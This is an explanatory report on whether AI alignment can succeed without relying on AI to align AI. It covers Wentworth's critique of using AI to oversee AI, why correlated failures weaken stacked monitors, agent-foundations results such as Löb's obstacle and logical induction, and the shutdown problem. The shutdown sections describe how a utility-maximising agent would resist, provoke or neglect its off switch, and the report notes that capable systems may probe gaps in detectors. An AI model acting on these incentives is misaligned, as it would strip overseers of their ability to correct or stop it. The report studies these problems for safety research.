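# The tractability of alignment strategies that do not rely on AI to align AI

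## What counts as aligning AI without AI

AI alignment is the task of building AI systems that do what people intend, including in situations nobody foresaw. The task is hard because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers, until its outputs score well on some measure, but the network may have learned something other than what the developers intended. The usual correction today is human feedback, in which raters compare outputs and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) point out that this relies on raters recognising good performance.

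That condition fails for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, because people cannot grade plans they do not understand. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal might also be able to stop anyone from correcting it, so alignment researchers want strong reasons to trust such a system before anyone runs it.

There are two broad routes to aligning AI. On the AI-assisted route, AI systems do much of the decisive research or oversight, typically with weaker systems helping to align stronger ones. On the human-led route, people do the decisive work through mathematics, formal analysis or the close study of trained networks, and AI is at most a minor tool. Part of the case for the AI-assisted route is the claim that human-led work is too hard or too slow to arrive in time.

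### The Godzilla argument

The best-known criticism of using AI to align AI borrows a joke about computer hardware. *The Slow Winter* (2013), a comic essay by James Mickens, imagines a processor designer whose transistors have shrunk so far that they misfire at random. The designer reads proposals to have software detect the faulty computations and run them again. Mickens wrote that software barely works even on good hardware, so asking it to correct hardware errors is like asking Godzilla to keep Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Japan.

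In *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth applied the joke to plans that use one AI to oversee another, set two AIs to debate each other, or have a roughly aligned AI help design the next one. Dung and Mai describe worked-out technical versions of several such plans. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge and training rewards the winner, on the assumption that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces that weaker AIs can handle, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the hope that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's error-ridden judgements will end up better than the supervisor. Experiments have found that effect, though not on every task.

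Wentworth argues that these plans are brittle. Something unforeseen always goes wrong, he says, so a plan has to leave people able to recover. Under these plans they cannot recover from a problem when the component they relied on to detect it is the one that failed. People ask an AI to oversee another AI because they cannot see the relevant problems unaided, so if the overseer misses one, people will miss it too. In a debate, people depend on the debaters to expose errors. When one AI builds another, the developers have no better test for misalignment in the child than the tests the parent already passed, because they would have used any better test on the parent.

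Wentworth therefore thinks that listing the known failure modes and fixing each one does not justify much confidence. In his example, the mayor of Tokyo hears a long and clever proposal for using Godzilla to fight Mega-Godzilla, cannot find a flaw in it, and should refuse anyway. This is the least persuasive part of the post, because the mayor's intuition comes from knowing what monsters do, and whether the AI systems in question are monsters is the point in dispute. One commenter complained that the same reasoning would rule out aircraft, since any safety scheme might fail and the plane would then fall. In the discussion, Wentworth gave a better version of the argument, which is that someone who understood Godzilla's internals and psychology in detail, and knew how tests on small lizards carried over to Godzilla, would have fallbacks when the first measure failed. He distrusts schemes for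 controlling something that nobody understands.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Engineers replied that Mickens's joke gets the engineering wrong. Server memory corrects flipped bits, disk arrays survive the loss of a disk, and data centres with hundreds of thousands of drives keep running even though drives fail constantly. Safety-critical machines run the same program on three processors and act only if the results agree. One commenter under *Godzilla Strategies* argued that if an AI fails with probability $P(F)$, and a second AI that watches it misses the failure with probability $P(M)$, the whole system fails with probability $P(F) \cdot P(M)$, which is smaller than either.

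Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. In general, the chance that both AIs fail is $P(F) \cdot P(M \mid F)$, the probability that the first AI fails times the probability that the watcher misses the problem given that failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each AI fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, they coincide once in a hundred times. But if the watcher shares the first AI's blind spots and misses nine in ten of its failures, the system fails nine times in a hundred, barely less than the first AI's ten in a hundred. Dung and Mai give an extreme case with ten safety layers that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, the probability is still 0.1, ten times that of a single layer with a failure probability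 of 0.01. Dung and Mai also compare seven alignment techniques against seven general failure modes and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of them, with notable variation. Their analysis is conceptual, and nobody has measured these correlations in systems of the relevant kind.

Wentworth expects the correlations to be high even if AIs do not conspire, because a new system that reasons in a way earlier systems did not would make every detector trained on those systems outdated at once. Another commenter added that a capable system may also look for gaps in the detectors. Similarly, a checksum, a short number computed from a file, catches random corruption but not deliberate changes by someone who also recomputes the number. Defending against an intelligent opponent is a computer security problem, so multiplying the detectors' small failure probabilities together does not show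 that the overall risk is small.

Wentworth's main answer to the engineers was that their examples rest on solid theory. Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming worked out how to send and store information through unreliable parts. A Hamming code protects $m$ bits of data with $r$ check bits, where $2^r \geq m + r + 1$, so that every single-bit error produces a different pattern in the check bits. For 64 bits, seven check bits are enough to correct any one flipped bit, and an eighth makes any two flipped bits detectable. The number of check bits grows only logarithmically with the amount of data, and the guarantee is a theorem. Wentworth said that an alignment counterpart of such a code would make him far more optimistic about using one AI to oversee another somewhere in the process. At present, nobody can say how many errors, of what kind, an AI overseer is guaranteed to catch.

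Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, reaches a similar conclusion from engineering practice. Byrnes is a physicist turned alignment researcher whose former colleagues built an instrument that had to work on its first trip into the Sun's corona. They first establish exactly what a device must do and in what conditions, then build models that predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts, and only then use those models to decide where they need spares. AI developers have nothing comparable. Byrnes writes that a car may be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and hardly work at all in cold rain. A commenter answered that a data centre will hold many AIs, and that if 99.9% of them are aligned, the problem resembles building reliable institutions out of unreliable people, which we know something about. That is a fair hope if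 the misaligned 0.1% turn up at random, but this is unlikely when the AIs are copies of a single network, all facing the same unfamiliar situation.

A more modest form of the redundancy reply holds up better. One commenter under *Godzilla Strategies* proposed, as one precaution among many, an AI overseer whose only possible output is a single bit that shuts down the system it watches. If it works, people have a chance to find out what went wrong, and if it fails, they are where they would have been without it. Wentworth did not really contest this. He said he objected to plans in which one AI saves people from another as the *primary* mechanism of alignment, and added that an extra safeguard is an improvement only if it cannot itself make failure more likely. The commenter had already acknowledged that it might, since people may trust the overseer too much and grow reckless, and repeated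 training may teach the watched system to evade it. This report uses "Godzilla strategy" in Wentworth's narrower sense, for a plan whose main mechanism is one AI overseeing, checking or designing another.

### Chains of small steps

Another commenter rejected the picture of two monsters and argued that a sensible plan starts with a Tokyo policeman, a roughly human-level system with which people can reach some mutual understanding. The policeman helps train a slightly more powerful policeman who still does what the first one wants, and the process repeats. Either the chain ends in an immensely capable police force that still serves the city, or some policeman reports that the next generation would be a Godzilla and that he does not know how to avoid it.

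Wentworth answered that a chain of a hundred creatures has a hundred places where something can go wrong. If each link holds 99% of the time and the links fail independently, the whole chain holds about 37% of the time. The reply was to run many interlocking chains so that no single broken link matters. But the same weakness may run through every chain, so correlated failures remain a concern. Wentworth's answer did not address the proposal's option to stop. If a system can truthfully report that it cannot vouch for its successor, its owners can halt the process and accept a delay instead of an unrecoverable error. The value of this option depends on whether the last trustworthy system in the chain can tell that it is the last, and on whether its owners would then halt.

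Another reply was that weaker parties often do well when several stronger ones compete for their favour, as small states do among great powers, and that splitting one large AI into two rivals does not add a monster to the total. Wentworth thought humans would matter too little in such a contest once AIs could easily copy themselves. A further reply was that he had looked only at the worst case, and that adding Godzilla might still lower the probability that Tokyo falls, even if a failed plan is just as bad as having no plan.

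By the end of the discussion, he had narrowed the post's claim. He said that Godzilla plans are brittle *by default*, but that one can work if someone can supply another component that does the hard part of alignment.

### The exchange with Lifland

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who studies AI risk, discussed this with Wentworth and later published a summary, cautioning that Wentworth had spoken off the cuff and might not endorse all of it on reflection. Lifland was most optimistic about plans in which weaker AIs align stronger ones. He noted that researchers already work this way to some extent, since every Google search passes through BERT, an early language model. He thought it decently likely that AIs too weak to be frightening could contribute at least half of the productivity in alignment research. Wentworth agreed that weak AI could help somewhat, but he expected the field to succeed or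 fail by too wide a margin for a doubling of output to change the result.

Lifland largely conceded that, but remained relatively optimistic for two reasons. First, he thought AIs might do far more than half of the work. A share of 90% or more did not seem crazy to him, although he put it below even odds. Second, he was less optimistic than Wentworth about the "tractability of non-Godzilla strategies", so Godzilla strategies still looked pretty good to him by comparison, even if their prospects were poor in absolute terms. Wentworth agreed that they differed over how much non-scary AI can help and how promising the alternatives are.

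The first point depends heavily on the AI being "non-scary". An AI able to do nine tenths of alignment research might itself be capable enough to need aligning, and then Wentworth's original worry returns. Lifland expanded on the second point in an interview with Gooen, *Eli Lifland on Navigating the AI Alignment Landscape*. He saw a good chance that alignment will at some point need a new conceptual insight, but he doubted that researchers would find it in time. He therefore favoured starting with experiments and AI help, and reaching the insight later, perhaps with the aid of much stronger AIs. His pessimism about human-led work was thus at least as much about the time available as about the difficulty of the ideas.

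### Where the line falls

Other researchers hold stronger views in both directions. Lifland told Gooen that Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, regards using AI to align AI as simply part of doing alignment research, and thinks the field is pretty much doomed without it. Lifland said the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment, regards it as about the most dangerous thing one could do with an AI. Some of this disagreement comes from the label "AI-assisted alignment", which covers everything from brainstorming to direct supervision of one AI by another. Lifland said people had partly converged on that name.

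One way to sort the cases is by who would notice if the AI's contribution were wrong. A researcher who finds papers with a search engine reads them herself, so she notices a bad result and loses only an afternoon. Her work is human-led, no matter which model ranks the results. Wentworth drew a similar line, saying that AIs serving as research assistants are basically not a Godzilla plan (his term for using one AI to keep another in check), because the standard brittleness does not really apply with a human in the loop.

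AI-written labels for network features are a harder case, because whether they count as using AI to align AI depends on who checks them. Researchers who study the insides of networks break the activity into features, which are recurring patterns that each seem to stand for something. A large network has far too many features for people to read through, so researchers can have a language model write a short description of each one. If people then test the descriptions, for instance by using them to predict which new texts will activate a feature, the model has saved labour but people still judge the results. If a verdict of "safe" rests on a million descriptions that only other AIs have examined, this is what Wentworth called a magic black box reporting on another magic black box, which he counts as a Godzilla strategy.

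An AI that designs its successor is the clearest Godzilla case, at least where people rely on the designer to get the successor's goals right. One commenter objected to Wentworth's parent-and-child argument here that the parent might be well aligned but less capable, so it could pass a test that a misaligned child would fail. That is possible, but the plan would then depend on the test, and someone would have to build one that works on a system more capable than any before it.

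Several lines of research fall on the human-led side:

- Agent foundations is mathematical research on what goal-directed agents are and on when people can trust or correct them.
- Work on natural latents looks for concepts that people and AI systems would both arrive at, so that people could locate those concepts inside an AI and refer to them.
- Formal work on trained networks seeks either proofs about their behaviour or heuristic arguments, which are formal estimates that assume independence wherever nobody has shown a correlation and that later findings can revise.
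- Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by its internal computations.
- Byrnes and a few others study how the brain's innate reward system gives rise to human social motives, in the hope that builders could give a brain-like AI a reward system with similar results.
- Learning-theoretic alignment, associated with the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, seeks theorems about agents that learn from experience, including bounds on how badly they can do while they are still learning.

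A ban on building superintelligence is not on the list because it is a decision about whether to build such a system, not how to align one. Some of Wentworth's commenters preferred a ban, and it is close to Mickens's own advice, which was to stop shrinking the transistors.

### Two senses of tractability

The tractability of a route is the chance that it succeeds with the people, money and time it can realistically get. Lifland's remark to Wentworth combined two questions, whether a route will work (absolute tractability) and whether it is more promising than its rival (relative tractability). A person can consistently doubt that either route will work and still prefer one, as Lifland did. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses limited confidence that people will be able to use weaker AIs to align smarter ones step by step, and deep scepticism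 about abstract decision theory work of the kind MIRI pursued.

Suppose, for illustration, that the human-led route has a 2% chance of success and the AI-assisted route has a 5% chance. The AI-assisted route is two and a half times as likely to succeed, but it still has a 95% chance of failing. If a convincing argument then cuts the human-led figure to 1%, the AI-assisted route becomes five times as likely to succeed as the human-led one, but its own chance of success does not rise and may well fall. If Wentworth is right that AI oversight succeeds only when something else does the hard part of alignment, and if that something is a theory or method that people would have had to produce, then an argument that lowers the odds of human-led research also lowers the odds of the AI-assisted route.

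## Mathematical theories of agents

Wentworth wanted an alignment counterpart of the Hamming code, a theorem that would let a designer know in advance which errors a system will survive. Agent foundations is the longest-running search for mathematics of that kind. Most of it began at MIRI, which hoped for a theory that would let designers predict, before running a design, whether it would stay safe as it became more capable. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) justifies this goal on the grounds that a superintelligent system would probably develop its own tools and strategies for exerting control, which leaves little room for learning by trial and error.

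The textbook theory of rational choice is a poor starting point, for reasons that *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys. The theory assumes an agent that stands outside its environment, models it in every detail and never has to think about itself. A real AI is part of the world it acts on, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world, and it has to reason about itself as a physical object that someone could copy or rewrite.

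### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own kind

Suppose designers want a guarantee $G$, for example that a machine never causes a catastrophe. They build an agent $A_1$ that acts only when it has a proof that the action preserves $G$. The proofs use a formal system $T$, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. $A_1$ later gets the chance to build a smarter successor, $A_2$, that follows the same rule with the same $T$. Approving $A_2$ looks safe, since it too will act only when it has a proof.

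But $A_1$ has to prove that whatever $A_2$ does will preserve $G$. It cannot check $A_2$'s actions one at a time, because if it could foresee them all, there would be little point in building a smarter agent. It knows only that for any action $b$ that $A_2$ takes, $T$ proves "$b$ preserves $G$". To get from "$T$ proves it" to "it is true", $A_1$ needs $T$ to prove $\Box X \to X$ for every relevant $X$, where $\Box X$ means "$T$ proves $X$".

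Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, rules this out:

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box X \to X), \text{ then } T \vdash X,$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". The proof is short. A standard trick of self-reference yields a sentence $\psi$ that $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box\psi \to X$. Because $T$ can check its own proofs, from $\Box\psi$ it derives both $\Box(\Box\psi \to X)$ and $\Box\Box\psi$, and these together give $\Box X$. Add the assumption $\Box X \to X$, and $T$ has derived $X$ from $\Box\psi$. That derivation is a proof of $\psi$ itself. $T$ can verify that it has proved $\psi$, which gives $\Box\psi$, and $X$ follows.

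*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) explains that a proof system can prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove the statement. So $A_1$ can approve $A_2$ only for actions that $A_1$ has already checked, and a system that endorsed all its own proofs would prove every statement, including $0=1$. The LessWrong reference page *Tiling Agents* calls this limit the Löbian obstacle. Giving the parent a stronger system only postpones the problem. If $A_1$ reasons in $T$ plus an axiom that $T$'s proofs are reliable, it can approve a successor that reasons in plain $T$. That successor then needs a child with a still weaker system, so each generation reasons in a weaker system than its parent did, although self-improvement is meant to make successors stronger.

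This is the formal version of one AI vouching for another, but unlike in Wentworth's worry, no agent makes a mistake or hides anything. The theorem does not show that $A_2$ is dangerous, only that $A_1$ cannot certify it by proof from inside the system they share. The usual reason for demanding proof extends Wentworth's point about long chains. A system that rewrites itself a billion times needs an error rate per rewrite well below one in a billion. Ordinary good judgement is not that reliable, and formal proof seemed the only method that might be.

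Bill Hibbard argued in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The proofs have to start from assumed probabilities, including the probability that the agent's own memory is reliable, and he considered those assumptions arbitrary. His objection seems right for any guarantee about the outside world, but it has less force for a narrower guarantee, such as that rewriting a program leaves its goal module unchanged.

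Logicians have found several partial ways around the obstacle, each with a drawback. Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), let the second agent think but not act, which turns the global question of trust into a narrower one that his logic can handle. For a self-modifying program, that could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes a logic of belief in which Löb's theorem is not derivable. Its agents never believe contradictions, but they do not always know whether they know something, so the step of the proof in which $T$ verifies its own proof has no counterpart. Limited computing power does not remove the obstacle, since Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for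 agents with finite memory and speed.

Löb's theorem also causes trouble when a proof-based agent reasons about its own choices. Stephen Casper's *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) lists "spurious proofs" among the weaknesses a very capable reasoner might have. In the standard example, an agent chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note by searching for proofs about what each choice yields. Let $X$ be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If the agent proves $X$, it takes the five. The first half of $X$ is then true, and so is the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of $X$ would make $X$ true. The agent's proof system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem $X$ is provable. An agent that finds this proof first takes the five. Its reasoning is valid, but it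 uses ordinary implication to mean "what would happen if". A replacement has to define what would follow from an action the agent provably does not take.

### Logical induction

An agent that cannot be certain of its own reasoning could assign probabilities to its conclusions instead, but standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including $1+1=2$, and the laws of probability forbid giving a consequence a lower probability than the statement that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of the digit as of $1+1=2$, even though a real reasoner that has not done the calculation should assign the claim a probability of about 10%.

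Garrabrant and colleagues addressed this by having the reasoner set prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Every day a slow theorem-prover adds to the list of proved sentences. A trader is a rule for buying and selling that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit, where the possible outcomes each day are those consistent with what the prover has shown so far. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits the market.

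Suppose the market prices "the $n$th digit of $\pi$ is a 7" at 20 cents for every large $n$. A trader can sell a share of each, pay out a dollar about one time in ten, and earn ten cents a share on average, forever. The condition rules this out, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. Similarly, if a trader can spot a pattern that makes a whole series of statements provable, prices have to reflect the pattern too, often long before the prover reaches the individual cases. The condition also makes the beliefs logically consistent in the limit.

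The results about self-trust matter most here. A logical inductor learns what its own current beliefs are. It also defers to its later self, in that its present probability for a sentence, given that its later probability will exceed $p$, is at least about $p$. Paradoxical sentences do not break the inductor. For example, its probability for "my probability for this sentence is below one half" converges to one half, where no efficient trader can profit from the remaining uncertainty. So the Löbian obstacle to this kind of trust in one's own reasoning goes away once beliefs come in degrees.

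Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it needs too much computation to be usable. It lists every polynomial-time trader, caps each one's losses, and merges them into a single firm in which traders further down the list get less money. On day $n$ it searches by brute force for prices at which the firm can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars however the sentences turn out. The firm's total gains therefore never reach one dollar, so no trader in it gets rich. But testing a single candidate list of prices requires going through every assignment of true and false to the sentences in play. For 300 sentences that can mean $2^{300}$ assignments, or about $10^{90}$, and there may be a great many candidates. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that the algorithm does not select what to reason about,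 and that its good properties hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they take effect.

For safety, that last limitation is worse than the running time. The criterion forbids unlimited profit at the reasoner's expense, so a reasoner can make any finite number of bad mistakes and still satisfy it. Suppose it once prices "this successor is safe" at 99 cents when the successor is unsafe. Some trader makes 99 cents, and the criterion still holds. A faster algorithm with the same guarantee would have the same problem. Today's trained networks were not built to satisfy the criterion, and no theorem connects the training of large networks to it.

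### Tiling theorems in 2025

Logical induction describes beliefs, but an agent also has to act. A property of an agent *tiles* if an agent with that property has no motive to change it, so the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returned to the self-trust problem with agents that maximise expected value instead of looking for proofs. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that expected-value maximisers tile.

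Demski and colleagues' agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, which is a table giving an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on what an agent outwardly does. Any policy that involves self-modification therefore has an equally valuable counterpart that produces the same behavior without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes a few lines, and Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying because an agent that fixes everything in one enormous calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot predict.

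UDT 1.0 is more realistic because it picks one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, has its memory wiped and chooses again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5 and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent expects its other self to press red, it also presses red and gets $5 instead of $10. To prove that UDT 1.0 tiles, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such coordination failures don't occur. They also assume that each self-modification changes the response to exactly one observation and cannot trigger further modifications. Finally, they assume that the agent's estimate of how good its future best choice will be is at least as high as the true value, even before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

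Demski and colleagues describe these as sketches and write that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they can give significant practical advice. This kind of theorem also has two inherent limits. First, "does not strictly prefer" allows ties, so an agent that finds a safeguard worthless but harmless might still drop it. Second, a tiling theorem concerns whether properties persist, whatever they are, so an agent that starts with the wrong goal would preserve that goal just as faithfully. Demski and colleagues hope that asking when humans can justifiably trust an AI will help identify which properties are worth preserving, but there is no theorem for that part yet.

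Giving these agents the beliefs of a logical inductor would remove the assumption that they can compute everything instantly, but this is hard to do. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has not had time to compute. The agent must also consider all the belief states it might later be in, but a sentence describing one complete belief state is far longer than any the inductor has assigned a probability to. An unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat deals with this length problem. Demski and colleagues offer conjectures about the remaining problems, and they expect even a successful version to be "still woefully unrealistic". A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes the chess-move assumption and finds that any error in the agent's forecast of its future choices adds to the final result without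 growing. This is mildly encouraging, but the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for every possible self-modification at once, and the note does not claim that tiling is then assured.

### The shutdown problem

A safe successor would matter less if people could always switch a bad one off. But an agent pursuing almost any goal achieves less of it once it is turned off, which gives it a reason to resist. *Corrigibility* means that an agent does not resist or manipulate people who want to correct it or shut it down. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), part of the annual survey Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists the tension between corrigibility and goal-seeking as a core problem. It counts six research agendas that address this tension, compared with 29 that address goals that generalise wrongly to new situations.

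In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky reduced the problem of shutting down an agent to a very simple model. An agent acts once, sees whether somebody has pressed a shutdown button, then acts again. If nobody has pressed it, the agent should maximise its normal utility $U_N$, a score for how good an outcome is. If somebody has, it should maximise a shutdown utility $U_S$, which is high when the agent switches off cleanly. The agent should neither prevent nor cause the press, and anything it builds should also obey the button.

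Simply switching the agent from one score to another when its shutdown button is pressed fails, because the agent then has a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose the agent expects 100 points if it carries on and 10 if it shuts down, and it thinks there is a 30% chance that the button will be pressed. If it leaves the button alone, it expects $0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 10 = 73$ points. If it disables the button, it expects 100, so it will give up as many as 27 points to do so. If shutting down scored higher than carrying on, the agent would try to get the button pressed instead.

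Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, compensates the agent for the loss. After a press the agent receives $U_S + \theta$, where

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}].$$

In the example, $\theta$ is 90, so the agent expects 100 points whether or not anybody presses the button, and it has no reason to cause or prevent a press.

The problem comes from the phrase "given no press". Suppose the world is equally likely to be in a good state, where carrying on is worth 120, or a bad one, where it is worth 80. If button presses are independent of the state, the agent expects 100. But if the agent arranges for people to press the button exactly when the state is bad, "no press" implies the good state. The agent then gets 120 when nobody presses and 120 in compensation when somebody does, so it gains 20 by getting itself shut down whenever the state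 is bad. One fix is to compensate the agent with what it would have earned in the same state had nobody pressed. It then gets 80 in the bad state, which removes the incentive.

Even a corrected agent is only indifferent to shutdown. If the wire to the button frays and mending it would lower the agent's score by one point, the agent leaves it broken, because it expects 100 points without a working button and 99 after the repair. It will also build helpers that ignore the button if building obedient ones would lower its score. Disobedient helpers make a shutdown go worse, but $\theta$ subtracts the expected shutdown score, so the compensation rises by exactly the amount the agent would have lost. For the same reason, the agent has no incentive to keep its work in good order in case someone stops it halfway. Soares and his co-authors concluded that no proposal they had examined met all their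 requirements and that even this toy version of the problem was wide open.

Later work has mostly made the difficulty more precise. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved theorems suggesting that agents which satisfy some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Demski and colleagues recast corrigibility as a tiling problem in which the AI should trust people and be content to let them make their own choices, including the choice to modify it. This is an appealing reformulation, but not yet a solution. A solution for the toy model also would not carry over directly to a modern system. Indifference adds a term to a utility function that the designers wrote down. A trained network has no explicit utility function to edit, and it is an open question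 whether it contains anything like a stable one.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme

Real systems learn their beliefs and goals, whereas the agents described so far are mostly given one or the other. Vanessa Kosoy's programme therefore starts from learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how quickly an algorithm improves with data. Its central quantity is *regret*, which measures how much worse the learner did than the best available policy would have done. The long-term aim is a mathematical account of agents that covers both humans and AIs and defines what it means for one to be aligned with the other. That definition would yield requirements for a training procedure.

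Standard regret bounds usually assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. For an agent inside the world this is hopeless, since the world contains the agent, other agents at least as complicated, and much else. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, drops the assumption by letting a hypothesis be incomplete. A Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set $C$ of distributions, and in the simplest case the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that does best against the worst member of the set:

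$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\mu \in C} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[U].$$

Suppose every even-numbered toss of a coin lands heads, while the odd-numbered tosses follow a process too complicated for the agent to model. A Bayesian agent must still assign a probability to each odd toss, and if all its candidate models are wrong, it has no guarantee of behaving sensibly. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold the hypothesis "even tosses land heads" and leave the odd tosses unspecified, so that $C$ contains every distribution consistent with that hypothesis. It bets confidently on even tosses and declines even-money bets on odd ones, because it loses them in the worst case. An agent that knows only part of the world can therefore have a guarantee about that part.

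Updating a set of distributions is harder than updating a single one. If the agent conditions each distribution on what it has seen, it may later want to abandon a plan it earlier thought best, which is the self-trust problem again. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping an extra number with each distribution, which records the expected utility from situations that did not occur.

Unlike much of agent foundations, this line of work has produced bounds of a kind familiar to machine-learning theorists. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy let nature choose adversarially from a set of distributions on every round. Their upper and lower bounds do not match, but they determine which classes of problems an agent can learn at a power-law rate. The bounds do not address computational efficiency, which matters a good deal for building such an agent.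 A bound for an explicit algorithm with a known hypothesis class also does not carry over to a transformer trained on internet text.

Another difficulty is traps, which are mistakes that cannot be undone. Learning algorithms usually achieve low regret through trial and error, which works only if every mistake is recoverable. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a regret bound for environments with traps by letting the algorithm occasionally delegate a decision to an advisor. The bound covers finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and it requires an advisor who avoids the traps. A person could be the advisor for a moderately capable system. With a superintelligence, the dangerous cases are those in which people cannot see the trap, so it is doubtful that a person could meet this requirement.

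### A thin record and a small field

MIRI has been fairly open about its slow progress. In a 2016 reply to reviewers published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that was assessing its work, MIRI said that implementing self-trusting reasoning in an existing theorem-proving program had been "slow going" because of rough edges in the software. In December 2020 it announced that the newer research directions it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. A MIRI employee, speaking for himself in late 2025, still considered the agent foundations team a clear success for its time, because many of its ideas became basic to later discussions of agency. He said that a more ambitious push around 2020 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. In 2024 MIRI concluded that alignment research would not finish in time, and it now spends most of its effort on public warnings and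 policy and supports only a small amount of technical work.

Defenders reply that hardly anyone has tried. In 2025, about three people worked full-time on Kosoy's programme and at most ten on tiling, while between 100 and 200 were reverse-engineering neural networks. Demski, who has left MIRI, had no funding for the tiling work when he advertised for colleagues in *Seeking Collaborators*. MIRI's total budget, only part of which paid for this research, stayed between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. For several of those years, MIRI also kept its research private by default because it feared speeding up AI development, so outsiders could not check or build on much of it.

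These facts explain the slow pace, but they are weak evidence that a larger field would move fast. *Understanding Trust* came nine years after *Logical Induction*, and the work of joining the two is still a list of conjectures. The toy shutdown problem can be stated on one page, yet philosophers and MIRI researchers have not agreed on a solution after a decade of studying it. On the other hand, a handful of people developed logical induction, which settled a question that logicians had discussed since at least 1950. With so few attempts, the record doesn't show whether the field needs fifty more good mathematicians or its problems are simply too hard.

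Some researchers think the field has picked needlessly difficult targets. A commenter under *Seeking Collaborators* argued that full self-trust matters for an AI that rewrites itself until it reaches superintelligence, but was more excited about systems in which the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while what it learns becomes very powerful. Proofs or weaker arguments about such systems might be easier to find. These systems are also more like today's networks, whose training procedure people still choose, although the resemblance weakens as AI systems do more of the design of their successors.

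Others have set a lower standard for success. The lead researcher of Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, commented under *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) that its work was meant to clarify the core alignment problems by formalising them, rather than to solve most of them. This would help people avoid or postpone the problems, or help other research programmes solve them more effectively. Agent foundations has arguably done some of this already. For example, anyone who proposes compensating an agent for being switched off can now quickly learn why it would let the off switch fall into disrepair.

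## The search for concepts that people and AI systems share

Wentworth has his own alternative to the Godzilla strategies he criticised. He and his research partner, David Lorell, want to find the concepts an AI uses internally, pick out one that describes what people want, and make the AI pursue it. They focus on trained systems, whereas MIRI's theorists mostly studied idealised agents.

### Reading concepts and redirecting a search

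In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth calls the programme a median happy trajectory, one of many possible routes. Researchers first come to understand agency and abstraction well enough to do interpretability that still works on unfamiliar systems. They then look through a particular AI's concepts for a good target, and finally "retarget the search". This last step assumes that a capable AI contains a general-purpose search procedure, which takes in any goal and returns a plan. People could then replace the goal without changing the procedure. They would not have to define human welfare in code, because the AI would already have learned a concept of it.

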